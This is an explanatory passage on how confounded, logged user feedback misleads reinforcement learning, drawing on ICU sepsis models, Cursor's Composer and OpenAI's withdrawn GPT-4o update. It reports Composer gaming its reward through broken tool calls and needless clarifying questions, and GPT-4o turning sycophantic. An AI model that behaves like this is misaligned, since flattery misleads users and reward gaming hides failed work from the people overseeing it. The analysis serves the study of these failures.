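Leaving comfort care in the data causes a different problem. In *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management*, Ren and Liao (2026) tested two models by raising only patients' recorded lactate, a sign of worsening shock. One model cut treatment by up to about 15%, and the other increased it by about 10%, as guidelines recommend. The model that cut treatment had the better standard scores, with an imitation error of 0.0098 against 0.0742. Ren and Liao believe it had copied doctors who withdrew drugs from dying patients, but they could not confirm this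 because the records do not label comfort care. The models also differed in several ways, so the comparison doesn't show which change fixed the problem.

Unrecorded end-of-life decisions can also bias a policy the other way. Komorowski, Rincon and colleagues (2026), in *Improving sepsis care with Artificial Intelligence*, warn that training a model on records in which every death counts as a failure pushes it towards more aggressive treatment, even for patients whose death no treatment could prevent.

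A doctor can reject a bad recommendation, but a chatbot's reply usually reaches its user without an expert checking it first. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave physicians imperfect AI advice on six difficult cases. Physicians who saw simple recommendations chose the optimal treatment 56.3% of the time. They would have chosen it 31.8% of the time if they had always followed the advice.

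### Broken tool calls in Composer

Cursor also trains its code-editing model, Composer, on users' reactions. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle of about five hours in which Cursor collects billions of tokens from live use, converts users' responses into rewards, updates the model, tests it and releases the new version.

Composer calls tools, for example to read a file or run a command. At first, the developers discarded every example with an invalid tool call. Training then made invalid calls more common on tasks where Composer was likely to fail. A discarded example causes no update, which amounts to a reward of zero, while a failed attempt gets a negative reward. On hard tasks, the updates therefore shifted probability from attempts with valid calls to invalid calls.

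Discarding examples with broken tool calls can also raise the measured success rate while the model completes fewer tasks. Suppose Composer completes 90 of 100 easy tasks and 20 of 100 hard ones, a success rate of 55%. If it then makes broken tool calls on 80 of the hard tasks, it completes only 94 tasks instead of 110, but its success rate on the 120 remaining examples is 78%. This is the selective labels problem again, but here the model's own output determines which outcomes are missing. The developers fixed it by counting broken calls as failures.

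A similar gap affected clarifying questions. Composer could not lose reward for code it hadn't written, so training made it ask questions instead of attempting risky edits. The share of responses with edits fell until the developers changed the reward. Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live use than on a benchmark, because real users are less forgiving. That is plausible for faults that users notice and react to, but the developers found the excessive questions by monitoring how often Composer edited code, not from the reward alone.

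### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, so that it flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI adds that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable responses and probably amplified the shift. It calls this an early assessment and does not measure how much the thumbs data contributed.

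A modest change in reward weights can make a model more flattering. Suppose a flattering reply scores two points lower than a candid one on the main reward and three points higher on thumbs ratings. If the main reward has a weight of 70% and thumbs ratings have a weight of 30%, the flattering reply scores half a point lower overall. Changing the weights to 55% and 45% puts it a quarter of a point ahead, and training then makes flattery more common.

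Confounding may have had little to do with this. If flattery really causes people to press thumbs-up, training on perfectly randomized logs would reward it too. The mix of users who leave feedback could have made the problem worse, but OpenAI reports nothing that would distinguish the two explanations.

Before the release, OpenAI ran an A/B test in which a small number of users tried the new model. Such tests track thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two responses, and usage, and the results suggested that users liked the update. Neither this test nor OpenAI's other standard evaluations tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. Long-term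 satisfaction is a better target, but it can only be measured late, so it would still need a surrogate.

### How training changes the next batch of data

A newly trained model affects who keeps using it and what they ask, so the next log has a different mix of users and prompts. Suppose the developer in the invented example draws the wrong conclusion from the first log and gives everyone short answers. Each month, 5% of beginners and 20% of experts leave.

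| | Beginners | Experts | Approval among remaining users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 60% |
| Month 2 | 950 | 800 | 61.7% |
| Month 3 | 903 | 640 | 63.4% |

Approval rises every month, although the answers haven't improved, because the users who approve least are leaving. The share of the original 2,000 users who are still there and approve falls from 60% to 49%.

The rising figure also gives the developer a reason to train further in the same direction. Old corrections stop working, since an adjustment that assumes half the population are experts is wrong by month 3. The experts who stay may also be the ones who don't mind short answers, in which case they differ from the experts in the earlier data. And because the model now writes few detailed answers, the log contains less and less evidence that detailed answers were better.

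*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares this shift to the feedback loops that arise when analysts repeatedly choose their next analysis based on earlier results. It treats the question of when optimizing a learned reward remains safe as an open problem. Retraining every five hours, as Cursor does, keeps the logged responses close to what the current model would write, but it cannot recover the reactions of people who have left.

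### Keeping some choices random

One remedy is to choose the kind of answer at random in a small share of conversations. Suppose the developer gives short or detailed answers with equal probability in 5% of conversations. The sample-size formula used earlier for trials gives about 1,470 conversations with each kind of answer for an 80% chance of detecting the five-point difference. Collecting that many would take about 59,000 conversations in all. Half of the random group would get the worse answer, resulting in about 73 fewer approvals over that period than if the whole group got the better one.

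Randomizing answer length does little harm, but randomizing drug doses could be unacceptable. Randomization also covers only the choices that the developer thought to randomize, and the developer has to keep randomizing after each update because the users keep changing.

Asking one user to compare two responses doesn't require such a reserve, but it takes up the user's time and records only an immediate preference. OpenAI's tests before the GPT-4o release included side-by-side comparisons, and these didn't prevent the release either.

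### Learning against the worst plausible confounder

When experiments are impossible, a learner can calculate bounds like those for the home visits and choose the action with the best guaranteed result.

*Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) extends this to sequences by also assuming the worst next situation whenever the log shows a different action. The paper tests the method on 12 Atari games, where an expert program received the whole screen as input but the learner received only part of it. In Pong, for example, the expert hit the ball to the centre when the opponent was stuck in a corner. Because the opponent was hidden from the learner's view, centre shots looked more effective than they were.

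On a scale where random play scores 0 and the expert scores 1, the cautious learner averaged 1.04 and a standard learner with the same data averaged 0.10. The cautious learner beat the expert in seven games. However, the test favoured the cautious learner because the researchers mostly hid things that the expert used but did not need to win. Li and colleagues warn that hidden factors such as mood and culture also distort the human feedback used to train language models, but they did not test their method on a language model.

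A learner that picks the option with the highest guaranteed approval can still choose wrongly. In the chatbot log, half the users got short answers and 76% of them approved, so short answers have a guaranteed approval of 0.5 × 76% = 38%, even if everyone else would have disliked them. For detailed answers, the figure is 24.5%. Both guarantees are correct, since true approval is 60% for short answers and 65% for detailed ones, but the learner picks short answers because their guarantee is higher.

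Other methods assume that hidden confounding has a limited strength and depart from current practice only if the change would help in the worst case within that limit. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) writes the goal as

max over π of min over Q of E_Q[Y(π(X)) − Y(π₀(X))]

where π₀ is the current policy, π is a candidate, and Q is any explanation of the log that stays within the limit. In simplified form, suppose the chatbot now gives everyone detailed answers, and the old log suggests that short ones would gain 27 points. If the developer allows for up to 20 points of bias, the worst case is a gain of seven, and the developer wrongly switches. Allowing for 35 points gives a possible loss of eight, so the developer keeps the detailed answers. The true bias is 32 points, but nothing in the log reveals that.

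*Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) reports that its method held up best in simulations as confounding grew. However, the researchers raised the assumed strength of confounding along with the true strength, which a developer does not know.

The range of values that hidden confounding allows also widens with the number of decisions. If a hidden confounder could make the weight for each decision wrong by 10%, the weight for a sequence of 20 could be wrong by a factor of 1.1²⁰, or almost seven. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (2020) found that simple worst-case bounds become almost useless even with negligible confounding. It obtained informative bounds by assuming that confounding affects only a single decision. When the range stays wide, *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends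 collecting new data that resolves the confounding instead of trusting the estimate.

Recorded variables that reflect a hidden confounder, called *proxies*, can sometimes narrow the range. Technical vocabulary, for example, can be a proxy for expertise. Liao, Ren and Yang (2026), in *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding*, combine several datasets with instruments and proxies. They prove that the resulting policy approaches the best available one as data accumulates. The proof requires that the proxies carry enough information about the confounder and that the assumed causal diagram is right.

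### Testing the finished model

A randomized test before release can reveal that a reward is misleading, as Meta's test of version 12 did. In the invented example, such a test would show 60% approval for short answers and 65% for detailed ones, regardless of the reward model's predictions.

Random assignment does not make an outcome measure any better. Testing the GPT-4o update on ten times as many users would only have made OpenAI more certain that people liked it. Cursor's A/B test of Composer has a milder form of the same weakness. In the test, edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in users' code, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Both are sensible measures, but an edit with an unnoticed bug also remains in the code and draws no complaint.

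A test therefore needs at least one measure that the training did not reward, such as the number of errors experts find in a random sample of responses. After withdrawing the update, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and would block a release over poor behaviour even when A/B results looked good.
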